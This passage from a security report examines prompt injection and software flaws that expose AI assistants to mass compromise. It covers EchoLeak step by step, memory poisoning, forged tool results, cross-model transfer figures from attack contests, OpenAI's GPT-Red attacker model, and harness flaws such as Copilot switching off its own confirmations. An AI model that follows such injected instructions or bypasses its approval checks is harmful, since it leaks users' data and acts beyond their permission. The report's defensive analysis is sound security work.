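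- **Without untrusted content**, the attacker has nowhere to put the instruction. An assistant that reads only documents its owner wrote is safe from strangers, as long as no stranger's text has found its way into those documents.
- **Without a way out**, the assistant may gather the user's passwords and even print them in its answer, but only the user sees them.

Microsoft 365 Copilot meets the first two conditions as soon as a company switches it on, because it reads both confidential files and incoming mail. *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*, a post on security researcher Johann Rehberger's blog Embrace The Red, therefore concentrates on the third. Ori Lahav of the security company Rubrik says the three conditions that create the risk also make an assistant useful, according to HeadTopics' *RubrikがMicrosoft 365 Copilotの脆弱性と攻撃手法ChatMateを公開*, a Japanese report of a November 2026 talk.

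The rule covers theft only. The resignation letter needed no private data, just an email from a stranger and a tool for sending mail.

### EchoLeak, stage by stage

Researchers at Aim Security reported EchoLeak in June 2025. It carries the number CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of software flaws, and it met all three of Willison's conditions in Microsoft 365 Copilot. It worked as follows:

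1. **Delivery.** The attacker sends an employee an ordinary-looking email, for which the employee's address is enough. Microsoft checks such text with a classifier, a program trained to spot instructions aimed at an AI. This email was worded as advice to its human recipient and never mentioned an AI, and the classifier let it through.
2. **Retrieval.** The email sits in the mailbox, perhaps unread. Some time later the employee asks Copilot a question about work. Copilot searches the employee's mail and files and adds the passages that seem most relevant to the context. A long email that touches on many subjects has more chances of matching the question.
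3. **Takeover.** The model now reads the attacker's text alongside the company's own documents. It follows the instruction to pick out the most sensitive details in the context.
4. **Packaging.** The model writes those details into the web address of an image and includes the image in its answer. Copilot was supposed to remove outside links from answers, but the filter missed one less common way of writing them.
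5. **Exit.** The employee's browser tries to load the image, as browsers do without asking. A security policy allowed images only from approved addresses. One of these belonged to a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch material from other sites on request, so the service contacted the attacker's server. The server's log then contained the full address, with the stolen details inside it.

Aim's account of EchoLeak already included the detour through Teams, although TechRadar presents the browser policy as Microsoft's later response to the flaw. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers before Aim published, and said no customers had been affected.

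EchoLeak was a zero-click attack. The employee asked Copilot a question, which is normal use, and didn't open the email or click on a link. The attacker had to wait for the question and could not choose it. Training staff to be suspicious of links would not have helped, although it might help against an attack like SearchLeak, which a careful person has one chance to avoid.

The chain depended on two different kinds of failure. The link filter and the list of approved addresses are ordinary software with definite rules, so Microsoft could permanently fix those particular flaws. The takeover in the third stage has no comparable fix, so an attacker who finds a new way to send data out can try the rest of the chain again.

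The same researchers, now at Cato AI Labs, did this in 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports three new attack chains, which the researchers call ReLeak. Each starts with an email and sends data out by a different route. In one, Bing fetched an image address that contained the stolen data. In another, Copilot created a document with such an address in it, and a Microsoft service that processes files in the background visited the address. The third used the sandbox in which Copilot runs short programs. The sandbox was meant to have no access to outside networks, but the researchers found a way round that restriction. Microsoft patched the sandbox route in September and the other two in November. Cato knew of no affected customers.

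Rubrik's attack, ChatMate, also went through the sandbox. According to HeadTopics, the sandbox could not reach the internet, but the machine running it could. Once a victim had given Copilot a malicious document, the attacker could question the victim's Copilot from another screen and read the replies, while the victim saw only a harmless answer about the document. Microsoft fixed the flaw in April 2026. Nobody has shown that criminals used any of these chains. But the exits include an image loader, a search engine, a file scanner and a code runner, all of which Microsoft built for other purposes, and any other feature that contacts another computer could become an exit too.

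### Planted memories and altered answers

The EchoLeak attack had to finish within one answer, but an assistant with memory gives an attacker more time. In a June post on protecting AI memory, Microsoft (2026) describes a hypothetical case based on patterns from real research. A user opens a shared document with hidden instructions, and nothing happens. Days later, a message in an unrelated conversation triggers the instructions. The assistant saves a note the attacker worded, and from then on the attacker receives every change to the user's schedule. By then the user has little reason to connect the leak with the document.

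Måløy found a simpler way into Copilot's memory and described it in June 2026 in the first part of a series called *Context Collapse*. When a user asked Copilot to summarise a malicious web page, the page could make Copilot save an unwanted memory. According to iTnews' *Microsoft can't kill dogged researcher's Copilot for Word worm*, the memory then persisted across the victim's web and work sessions until somebody deleted it by hand. Microsoft credits Rehberger with finding the problem first, and also credits Måløy and a third researcher, Gal Zror.

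The security company Varonis reached the same result separately. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* reports that the memories Varonis planted survived changing the victim's password, ending all open sessions and re-enrolling the device. These are standard steps after a break-in, but they fail here because the instruction is part of the victim's own data and the attacker isn't using the victim's password.

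Microsoft fixed Måløy's memory flaw for every customer without their having to do anything. Such a fix stops an attacker from planting new entries, but it doesn't necessarily remove those already planted. After a large-scale attack, the vendor would have to find the false entries among the genuine ones of millions of users. Microsoft 365 Copilot records memory updates in each organisation's audit log, which would make the search easier.

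Persistence also means that Willison's conditions no longer have to hold in the same session. An assistant might read the attacker's page on Monday while logged out of everything, then open the company accounts on Thursday with the planted note in its context.

The second part of Måløy's series concerns Copilot in Outlook. According to iTnews, hidden instructions in an outside email could shift appointment times in the daily summary, insert internal material into a reply addressed to the attacker, and make Copilot report that the organisation was under cyberattack. For the false cyberattack report, Måløy used a forged tool result, which was text in the email that resembled what the harness adds after running a tool. The forgery works because the model can judge where text came from only by how it looks.

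Two of these three attacks steal no data, so they don't need a way to send it out. The user asks a question and gets a wrong answer from a source they normally trust. In a similar test, hidden text in an email led Copilot to add phishing-style security alerts to its summaries, according to TechRepublic's *Researchers Uncover New Phishing Risk Hidden Inside Microsoft Copilot*. Results varied between versions of Copilot, and the one in Teams reproduced the attacker's text most often.

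Microsoft Security Response Center's *CVE-2026-55145 Outlook Copilot Tampering Vulnerability* (2026) rates the Outlook flaw at 6.3 out of 10, with no known exploitation. Although the title calls it tampering, Microsoft scored its effect on confidentiality as high and its effect on data integrity as low. The low integrity score seems fair for one wrong calendar entry, but it is less obviously right for a false report of a cyberattack that thousands of employees receive on the same morning.

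This fix works only if the customer's administrator switches on Outlook's tagging of mail from outside the organisation. Microsoft's software then isolates such mail and processes it before Copilot receives it. Customers who haven't switched tagging on lack this protection, even though Microsoft runs Copilot centrally. The tag records where a message came from, which the model can't establish for itself, but it presumably doesn't help against a message from a colleague's hijacked account.

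*Context Collapse, Part 3* (Måløy, 2026) describes an attack in Word, where a document can make Copilot copy the hidden instructions into the next document. Måløy reports that this attack, unlike the first two, still worked when he published it in July.

### How many assistants a stranger can address

All these attacks begin with text an outsider has put where an assistant will read it. OpenAI lists emails and attachments, calendar invitations, shared documents, forums, social media posts and arbitrary web pages, and calls this attack surface "effectively unbounded". Attackers can also use code repositories, the shared folders where programmers keep a project. Knostic, a company that sells protection for coding assistants, points out that an attacker who hides text in a repository needs no access to the chat box, because the assistant reads the project's files automatically.

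| Channel | What a stranger needs | When an assistant reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Mail | An address | When the user asks for a summary, or a search finds the message relevant |
| Calendar | An address, and a calendar that accepts outside invitations | When the user asks about upcoming appointments |
| Web page | A page of their own, or a comment on somebody else's | When a search or a link leads the assistant there |
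| Shared file | A way into the victim's storage, such as a download or a shared folder | When the user attaches the file, or a search finds it |
| Code repository | A public project, or a contribution to one | When a programmer opens the project with a coding assistant |

Mail is the most direct of these, because the attacker chooses the recipients, but many messages never reach an assistant. Suppose, with invented figures, that an attacker writes to ten million addresses and that one in fifty belongs to somebody whose assistant reads their mail. That leaves 200,000 addresses. If spam filters stop 95% of the messages, 10,000 arrive, and if half of those end up in an assistant's context, 5,000 assistants read the instruction. This estimate doesn't cover how many of them follow it. Bulk mailings are also the easiest for spam filters to catch, because the filters are good at recognising one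 text sent to millions of people.

How much of a user's mail an assistant reads depends on the request. "Summarise today's mail" makes the model read every new message, whereas a question about one contract makes it read only the messages that match. Agents that watch a mailbox continuously, such as OpenAI's dots, don't wait for a request.

Calendar invitations may reach people even if their mail filters are strict, because some calendars add invitations before the recipient accepts them. In 2025 Ben Nassi, Stav Cohen and Or Yair used instructions in calendar invitations to make Google's Gemini operate lights, shutters and a boiler in a smart home.

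One copy of hidden text on a web page can reach every assistant that visits, without the attacker having to send it to anyone. The attacker doesn't need to own the page either. OpenAI gives the example of a comment or review beneath a holiday listing. The difficulty is getting assistants to visit the page. A new page on an obscure site may never come up in a search, but a comment on a popular page or a break-in at a well-known site reaches an existing audience. Code repositories work in much the same way. They have fewer readers, but those readers' assistants often have permission to run programs.

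In February, Microsoft (2026) reported that companies had put hidden instructions for AI assistants behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on web pages. Clicking one opened the visitor's assistant with a request already filled in, which included an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first. Microsoft found more than 50 different prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries, along with free tools for making more. It didn't count the people affected, so the number of assistants that stored such a memory is unknown. The companies wanted customers and stole no data, but a thief could use the same kind of button.

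## Whether one attack works on many assistants

A hidden instruction that reaches a million assistants is little use to an attacker if only a few follow it. How many follow it depends largely on how similar the assistants are. Security specialists argued over the same question about Windows PCs twenty years ago.

### The monoculture debate

The best-known statement of the danger appeared in September 2003, eight months after Slammer. Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003), in *CyberInsecurity*, argued from five premises:

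1. Modern societies depend on networked computers for electricity, food distribution, air traffic control and much else.
2. Nearly all the computers that ordinary people use run Windows. One estimate gave it 94% of US consumer sales in 2002.
3. Machines that run the same system have the same flaws, so an attack doesn't have to guess what it will find on the next one.
4. An attack that spreads between such machines can run through most of them, which the paper calls cascade failure.
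5. Spare machines protect against random breakdowns but not against a cascade, because the spares have the flaw too.

*CyberInsecurity: The Cost of Monopoly* concluded that only a variety of operating systems would help. It said the risk would be removed by a rule that no operating system may run on more than 50% of the computers in a critical industry or a government. This is an overstatement, since one attack could still reach half of the machines.

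The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade body that had opposed Microsoft in antitrust cases, published the paper, and much of it is about competition policy. According to eWeek, Daniel Geer said that because of the paper he lost his job at @Stake, a security company that did business with Microsoft.

Bruce Schneier, one of the seven authors, later thought the original analysis was too simple, though he still called monocultures dangerous in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (Schneier, 2010). Computers with the same operating system differ in their firewalls, antivirus programs, settings and patches. By his figures, the Storm worm infected between 1 and 10 million of more than a billion possible victims. Variety also costs money and requires expertise, and one system that experts have locked down can be safer than two that administrators only half understand. South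 American farmers grow hundreds of kinds of potato, but a company might manage two operating systems, and so few alternatives add little protection. A mixed network can be easier to break into, because the attacker can choose the weaker system.

A popular product also has more people looking for its flaws and more money to fix them. Securosis' *Ranum's Right, for the Wrong Reasons* (2010), a comment on Schneier's exchange with the critic Marcus Ranum, notes how much had changed since 2003, when hardly anyone expected Microsoft to take security seriously.

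These objections don't all apply equally well to assistants. A hosted assistant lacks many of the differences that Schneier credits with slowing Storm, because the vendor runs much the same software and filters for everybody. The point about money is stronger, since a vendor with a billion users can pay for security work that a small rival can't afford. The point about mixed networks holds for a single company whose machines trust one another, as in the NotPetya attack, but not for ten million separate people, because breaking into one person's assistant gives an attacker no access to a stranger's.

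People can end up in a monoculture even when they choose freely. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed this in 2021 with a model of two firms that rank the same job applicants. Each firm can use its own recruiters or an algorithm available to both. If the algorithm is somewhat more accurate than the recruiters, each firm does better by adopting it, whatever the other does. But then both make the same mistakes, and together they can end up with worse hires than if neither had adopted it. The model doesn't include an attacker, but choosing an assistant is a similar problem. Choosing the best product makes sense for each person, but it adds a risk for everyone else that the person choosing doesn't bear.

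### What shared risk changes

Suppose each of 1,000 organisations has a 1% chance of a break-in every year. The expected number of victims per year is 1,000 × 0.01 = 10, however the risks are related. If the risks are independent, most years have around ten victims, and fewer than one year in 600 has more than 20. If the whole risk lies in one component that all 1,000 use, there are no victims in 99 years out of 100 and 1,000 victims in the remaining year.

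Splitting the organisations between several products gives results in between, here on the assumption that the products' flaws are unrelated:

| Arrangement | Expected victims a year | Chance of at least 100 victims | Chance of at least 500 | Chance of all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent risks | 10 | Practically zero | Practically zero | Practically zero |
| Ten products, 100 users each | 10 | 9.6% | About 2 in 100 million | Practically zero |
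| Two products, 500 users each | 10 | 2% | 2% | 0.01% |
| One shared product | 10 | 1% | 1% | 1% |

Schneier's view that two systems are little better than one is therefore only partly right. A second product makes losing everything a hundred times less likely but doubles the chance of losing at least half. Which effect matters more depends on how much worse a very large loss is than a smaller one. Security firms can help ten victims in a year, but if there were a thousand on the same day, most would have to help themselves.

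Even a weak correlation between organisations' risks makes bad years much worse. If *n* organisations each face a probability *p*, and the correlation between any two of them is ρ, the variance of the number of victims is *np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*n* − 1)ρ]. Its square root, the standard deviation, measures how far a typical year is from the average. With 1,000 organisations and a 1% risk, it is about 3 victims when ρ is 0, 32 when ρ is 0.1 and 99 when ρ is 1. Calculations that multiply the separate probabilities for each machine ignore this correlation. A reader commenting on Schneier's *Monocultures and Operating Systems* made that objection in 2005, pointing out that company administrators install the same versions and patches on every machine.

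The table assumes that the products' flaws are unrelated, which is a weak assumption for AI assistants. If half of the attacks that broke one of two products also broke the other, the chance of losing all 1,000 organisations in a year would be 1 in 200 instead of 1 in 10,000. How much a second vendor protects against such a loss depends on transfer, meaning how often an attack made for one model or product also works on another.

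### Which flaws carry over

An attack that exploits a harness flaw works on every copy with the same version and settings. It would usually fail against a rival product with different code, unless the rival has reused the same component, as Microsoft did with OpenClaw.

Products from different vendors also share protocols, the agreed rules by which programs exchange data. Many assistants connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, published it in 2024, and its main competitors have adopted it. A mistake in the protocol would affect every product that follows it, while a mistake in one company's code for applying it affects only the products that use that code. Vendors can hardly avoid this shared risk by using different protocols, since, as Schneier accepted, computers need common ones to communicate.

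Add-ons can also work across vendors, since a skill made of written instructions may run unchanged in several products. The number of installations limits how many users the skill can reach, and whether a malicious sentence in it succeeds depends on the model that reads it.

The same attack can have different results on identical copies of a model because the rest of the context differs. For example, a model may follow an instruction in one mailbox and ignore it in another. Two models with no code in common may also both follow the instruction, because their makers trained them on similar text to do similar work. Researchers therefore have to measure how widely an attack works, since they can't determine this by comparing the models' code.

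Language models tend to make similar mistakes. In 2025 Elliot Kim, Avi Garg, Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The larger and more accurate models had strongly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. The questions were not attacks, though, and models' responses to an attacker might follow a different pattern.

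### How well injections transfer between models

Two public contests give more direct evidence. Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems, ran both with support from AI companies and government institutes. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports on one held in March and April 2025. Nearly 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts to get agents built on 22 models to break their rules, and more than 62,000 succeeded. Indirect injection succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for direct injection.

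The organisers then took attacks that had worked against one model and tried them on the others. Models from the same company, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, tended to have the same weaknesses. Attacks that had worked against the more robust models also tended to work on the weaker ones.

A second contest, in late 2025, is closer to mass compromise because it tested only indirect injection and usually required the assistant's answer to hide the attack from the user. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

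Researchers reran 2,679 successful attacks on all the models to measure how well attacks transfer. The 44 that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. Attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, a model from Alibaba that anyone can download, worked 25% to 64% of the time on the more vulnerable models, but 0% of the time on Opus 4.5 and 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Results also differed between models for AgentWorm, a self-copying attack.

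An attacker who wants to practise without alerting a vendor would naturally use a downloadable model on a private machine. On these figures, that practice prepares the attacker well for weaker models but is nearly useless against the strongest. An attacker who finds a way past the strongest model also has a fair chance against most of the others. Using a second vendor therefore protects less against the most skilled attackers than against ordinary ones.

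Some attacks also worked in many situations. One group of 63 nearly identical texts told the assistant that it was in a simulation with its own control panel. These texts succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models, and the attacker had to change only a few words to fit each new task. This matters for mass compromise because an attacker can't write a separate text by hand for each of a million victims.

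The transfer figures may be somewhat high. Contestants could see what worked on one model and adapt it for the next, so some attacks had already been tried on several models before the rerun. Contestants also knew more than a stranger would, since they saw the conversation before the injection and knew exactly which tool request they had to cause. Each rerun changed the model but kept the scenario, so the figures measure transfer between models more than between users.

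### GPT-Red

Human contestants can only try so many attacks. OpenAI has trained a language model, GPT-Red, to write them, and keeps it for internal use. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, describe the training as self-play, in which GPT-Red and a group of defender models learn by competing. A round goes as follows:

1. The training program chooses an ordinary task, such as a web search or a coding job, and a defender to carry it out.
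2. It chooses a place that an outsider could plausibly control, such as the body of an email, and a harmful goal, such as sending out a password.
3. GPT-Red writes an attack, tries it on the defender, sees what happened and revises it, often many times.
4. GPT-Red submits a final version. Automatic checks reject it if it alters anything that a real outsider couldn't.
5. The defender does the task with the attack in place. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack reaches its goal, and the defender earns one if it resists and finishes the task.
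6. The program adjusts both models to make rewarded behaviour more likely.

GPT-Red began as a copy of GPT-5.5, and its training used about as much computing power as OpenAI uses for the same stage of its main products. Early versions trained against only one defender tended to settle on a narrow type of attack. Training against several taught GPT-Red to look for each defender's particular weakness. Attacks that an early version found against one of nine defenders did not always work on the other eight. This is only weak evidence against the idea that a single text could work on every assistant, because the training rewarded attacks that fitted their target and gave no extra reward for attacks that worked everywhere.

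OpenAI's public announcement, *GPT‑Red* (2026), reports on a replica of Dziemian and colleagues' contest with GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-Red found a working attack in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for the human contestants. Not all of that lead came from its special training. GPT-5.5, which didn't have that training, did about as well as the humans when it couldn't test its attacks on the target first, and much better when it could. A criminal can't use GPT-Red, but could use another model and test attacks in the same way. Wallace and colleagues add that humans may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red wouldn't.

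In another test, GPT-Red attacked an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It practised on a simulation, then used the resulting attack on the real machine. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it at the same price, and cancel another customer's order. This shows that an attack can transfer from a simulation to a live system, although this simulation was an unusually close copy of the target.

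OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. It credits this training with a sixfold drop in failures on its hardest direct injection test, compared with its best model from four months earlier. GPT-5.6 Sol, the released version, failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. Both figures are for direct injection, which matters less for mass compromise.

GPT-5.6 did less well against indirect injection, though still better than its predecessors. GPT-Red's success rate in the contest replica fell below 4%. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over half and 89% of attacks that were particularly strong or involved kinds of task that OpenAI had kept out of training. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* concludes that the security of agents still depends on the permissions and controls around the model.

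The exact factor of six is also hard to attribute to GPT-Red, because the two models being compared differ in other ways. In a controlled experiment, though, small defenders trained against a learning attacker became more robust than those trained against a fixed one, which supports the method.

Wallace and colleagues list further limits. GPT-Red had less training on images and on attacks spread over several messages, and they call robustness "far from solved". OpenAI also tests its models with GPT-Red, which helped train them, so a good score partly reflects training against GPT-Red's usual attacks. The tests leave out the finished product's protective filters, so they understate how well the product resists attacks.

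### Success rates in newer models

Later models have better scores. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with that model, reports that resistance to GPT-Red's indirect injections rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. The failure rate therefore fell about eighteenfold, from 3.77% to 0.21%, compared with the sixfold drop above. Indirect injection is also the kind of attack that matters more here.

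Anthropic's results also improved. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* describes a Gray Swan test in which strong attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases on the first attempt, 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within 100. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that Gray Swan's success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0% for the later Opus 5, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. It also reports no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios. If each scenario were one independent trial, a true success rate of 2.3% would still produce no successes about 5% of the time.

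| Model | Test | Success rate of attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Public contest, all attempts | 0.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan's strong attacks, one attempt | 4.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic's browser test, model alone | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic's browser test, with improved safeguards | 1.4% |
| GPT-5.6 | GPT-Red in the contest replica | Below 4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan, up to 15 attempts | 2.0% |
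| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-Red's indirect injections | 0.21% |

The four figures for Opus 4.5 differ by a factor of 16. The contest counts every attempt by every contestant, including weak ones, while Gray Swan's test starts from strong attacks. In the browser test, Anthropic used an automated attacker that could adapt over 100 attempts. A rate is hard to interpret without knowing the test that produced it, and rates from different companies are rarely comparable. VentureBeat compared safety documents from spring 2026 and found that Anthropic gave results for repeated attempts, OpenAI gave a single score based on known attacks, and Google published no injection test for its Gemini 3 models.

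Known attacks are also an easy test. GPT-5.6 resisted every attack in the collection from the 2025 contest, but a real attacker would write new ones after seeing those fail. Dziemian and colleagues note that adaptive attacks have beaten defences whose makers had reported an attack success rate of zero.

### What a low rate means for ten million users

If ten million assistants read a hidden instruction that succeeds 0.1% of the time, the expected number of victims is 10,000. At Astra's rate of 0.21%, it would be 21,000. But an average of 0.1% can describe very different situations, and the danger of mass compromise depends on which one is true.

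An attack mailed to 10 million assistants could produce about 10,000 victims in either of two ways. Each assistant might have a one-in-a-thousand chance of following the attack every time it arrives, in which case a second mailing would produce about 10,000 more victims. Or the attack might always work on one assistant in a thousand, because of how its owner has set it up, and never on the rest, in which case a second mailing would add none.

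An average success rate of 0.1% could also mean that one attack in a thousand works on nearly every assistant and the other 999 work on none. An attacker who picked an attack without testing it would almost always fail, but one who first tried a thousand attacks on a private account would find the one that works and could use it on almost all ten million assistants.

The contest results suggest that success depends heavily on which attack is used. Only 0.5% of all attempts on Opus 4.5 succeeded, but when Dziemian and colleagues reran attacks that had already beaten a Claude or GPT model, those attacks succeeded again against the same model at least half the time. An attacker who tests attacks before sending them should therefore expect a far higher success rate than the published average. How much higher is unclear, because the reruns used the same scenario, while the assistants of ten million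 real users would each read the attack alongside different mail and files.

Attackers can also try the same victim more than once. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. For example, if each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

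Real attempts are not independent, as the results for Opus 4.5 show. The success rate was 4.7% at the first attempt. If attempts were independent, it would rise to 38% after ten attempts and 99% after 100, but Gray Swan measured 33.6% and 63%. For Opus 5, TechFeed, a secondhand source, gives 0.2% for a single attempt, which would imply 3.0% after 15 independent attempts. The measured rate was 2.0%. Some scenarios evidently take many more attempts to break than the average suggests.

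Personal settings could have the same effect among real users. Repeating an instruction to send mail doesn't make it more likely to work on someone who has never given the assistant permission to send mail. In the extreme case, where an attack always works on 1% of users and never on the others, 100 attempts on each user succeed against only 1% of them, rather than the 63% expected if every attempt had an independent 1% chance. For a given average success rate, any lasting difference between users lowers the share of users against whom repeated attempts succeed.

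Two identical assistants can respond differently to the same email because the choice of each token is usually partly random. An attack may therefore fail on some of them, but the attacker can try again and may succeed the next time. This randomness matters little when an attack almost always or almost never works. An attack that works 95% of the time compromises nearly all of the assistants on the first attempt, and repeating a text that the model always recognises as an attack doesn't help the attacker.

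Vendor filters make the users' risks correlated again, because the same filter protects all of them. Text that gets past it for one user will probably get past it for the next, and once the vendor has updated the filter to recognise an attack, that attack fails for everybody. Filters can help a lot, as the drop from 8.0% to 1.4% in Anthropic's browser test shows. A hundred attempts on each of ten million people would give the vendor a billion chances to notice the attack, so the later attempts would probably face a better filter than the early ones. The attacker can respond by having a language model reword every message, and the vendor then needs a filter that recognises the method in new texts.

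## Software flaws, poisoned updates and malicious add-ons

A flaw in the software around the model can give an attacker control even if the model ignores hidden instructions. An attacker can also put malicious code or instructions into an update or add-on that users then install. Training a model to resist hidden instructions doesn't fix flaws in the code that runs its tools, and it offers little protection against an update that replaces that code.

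### Flaws in the harness and its connectors

Until 29 January 2026, a visit to one malicious web page could give an attacker control of an OpenClaw agent and the computer it ran on. *1-Click RCE To Steal Your OpenClaw Data and Keys (CVE-2026-25253)* (2026) describes how the security company depthfirst found the flaw. Owners manage OpenClaw through a control page in their browser. This page connects to the gateway, the part of the harness that links the model, the tools and the owner's accounts. A crafted link could make the page connect to an attacker's gateway without asking the owner, and send the attacker the owner's access token. With that token, the attacker could turn off the confirmation prompts and the sandbox, then run any command on the computer.

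The attack did not involve the model. Most owners run OpenClaw so that only their own computer can reach it, but this didn't protect them because the attack went through the browser on that computer. The fixed version prompts the owner to confirm any new gateway address.

The share of affected users is less certain than the published percentages make it look. SecurityScorecard's *Beyond the Hype* reports that 15,200 of 42,900 internet addresses with an exposed control panel, or 35.4%, appeared to let an attacker run code. Infosecurity Magazine, reporting earlier results from the same scan, gives 12,812 such instances and describes 63% of all deployments as vulnerable. SecurityScorecard also found that 78% of control panels still displayed one of the product's two older names, and inferred from this that most exposed instances lacked the fix.

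The 35.4% covers three flaws fixed in the same release, not CVE-2026-25253 alone. It also doesn't show which users were at risk from this flaw, because an attack required the owner to open a link or page and could reach private instances that scans can't detect. The figures are more useful as a rough guide to how many owners had not updated soon after the fix, which might be from a third to nearly four-fifths.

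In early February, CISA noted in the public record kept by MITRE (2026) that a working demonstration existed and that the attack gave total control, but rated it as not automatable, presumably because it requires a click. That rating is only mildly reassuring about mass compromise, since an attacker can automatically send the same link to every address on a list.

SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* reports that the number of exposed instances grew after the fix because new users arrived faster than old ones secured their installations. *ASTELD* (2026), an academic case study of OpenClaw, later repeated other sources' reports of more than 500,000 internet-facing instances, of which over 15,000 were open to known attacks. These figures imply that about 3% were vulnerable, but that share may not be accurate, because the 15,000 is very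 close to SecurityScorecard's figure from February and may come from a different scan than the 500,000.

Researchers have also found many other flaws in OpenClaw. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) counts 470 security advisories between 31 January and 15 April. The first 73 came from one coordinated audit, and another 150 followed in the second half of February, while the maintainers were still merging the first fixes. The gateway and the code that receives outside messages had the most advisories. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) puts the total at 602 by 15 May. A high count partly reflects how many people were looking, and a product with no advisories may never have been audited. Even so, an owner who updated once a month would have spent most of that spring running a version with publicly documented flaws.

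Many owners of similar software update far less often. *Ollama in the Wild* (2026) followed internet-facing copies of Ollama, a program for running language models on one's own computer, through five security fixes. By the end of the study in February, only 0.43% to 2.90% of the addresses with an outdated version had upgraded. Another 30% to 65% had disappeared from view, and 882 to 1,796 new addresses had appeared already running a version older than the fix. An outdated version isn't always exploitable, and an address that disappears may come back as another one, but very few owners seem to have installed an update because of a warning.

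The connectors between an assistant and other services can also have flaws. Many use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which links a client in the harness to a server, a separate program that gives access to something like a calendar or a database. When the two connect, the server sends a list of its tools, each with a plain-language description, and the harness adds these descriptions to the context. If the model then outputs a request for one of the tools, the client passes the request to the server and returns the result as more text. A server may run on the user's machine or on someone else's, where it can serve many users at once. The project's blog, Model Context Protocol (2025), reported 10,000 active servers and over 97 million monthly downloads of its development kits. An unknown share of those downloads comes from automated builds, so the download count is a poor guide to the number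 of users.

Early assistants could connect only to local MCP servers, so many people installed mcp-remote, a small program that passed messages to remote ones. When a remote server requires a login, it sends mcp-remote the address of a web page to open. Some versions did not check that address properly before passing it to the operating system, so a malicious server could send a command instead. Researchers at the security company JFrog discovered this flaw, CVE-2025-6514, and described it in *Critical RCE Vulnerability in mcp-remote* (2025). On Windows, the server could run any command. On macOS and Linux, it could start programs but had less control over what they did.

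The package had more than 437,000 downloads at the time, according to BeyondMachines. One person can download a package many times, so this was not a count of people at risk, though news reports often treated it as one. An attacker also needed the user to connect to a malicious or hijacked server, or to use an unencrypted connection on a network the attacker controlled. CISA recorded no exploitation in July 2025 (MITRE, *OS command injection in mcp-remote when connecting to untrusted MCP servers*, 2025). In the worst realistic case, an attacker who broke into one popular MCP server could have attacked every user who connected to it through an old version of mcp-remote.

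Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant that runs inside programmers' editors, had a flaw that used MCP in another way. A project folder could contain settings that named a local MCP server and the command to start it. Wiz's *MCP Auto-Execution* reports that once a programmer had opened the folder and activated the assistant, it ran the command without asking. The command could steal the programmer's cloud credentials. *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026), from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, says instead that the user first had to mark the folder as trusted when prompted. The two accounts may describe different steps, but programmers who open other people's code all day probably click through such prompts. AWS learned of the flaw on 20 April 2026 and released a patch on 12 May, and the affected component updates itself for most users, according to SC Media.

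### When the model can change its own settings

Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot* describes CVE-2025-53773, a flaw in the coding assistant made by Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub. Johann Rehberger reported it in June 2025. An attacker placed instructions in a source file, web page or bug report that Copilot would read. Copilot normally needed the programmer's approval to run a command, but it could edit project files without approval. One of those files held the editor's settings, including one that turned off every confirmation. The injected instructions made Copilot change that setting and then run a command.

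Microsoft could at least stop the model from editing the setting, and it released a fix in August. CISA again recorded no exploitation in MITRE (2025). Rehberger had also pointed out that the same result could come from other files in the same folder, including settings for MCP servers and for other coding assistants on the machine. In November another researcher, Ari Marzuk, wrote that he had bypassed the fix and that Microsoft had issued a new one. His post was collected by Intruder, a site that tracks discussion of security flaws.

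A more robust model would have helped only somewhat. The Stack reports that when Michael Stepankin of GitHub tested attacks on the same product, Claude Sonnet 4 resisted them best, but he could still trick it reliably.

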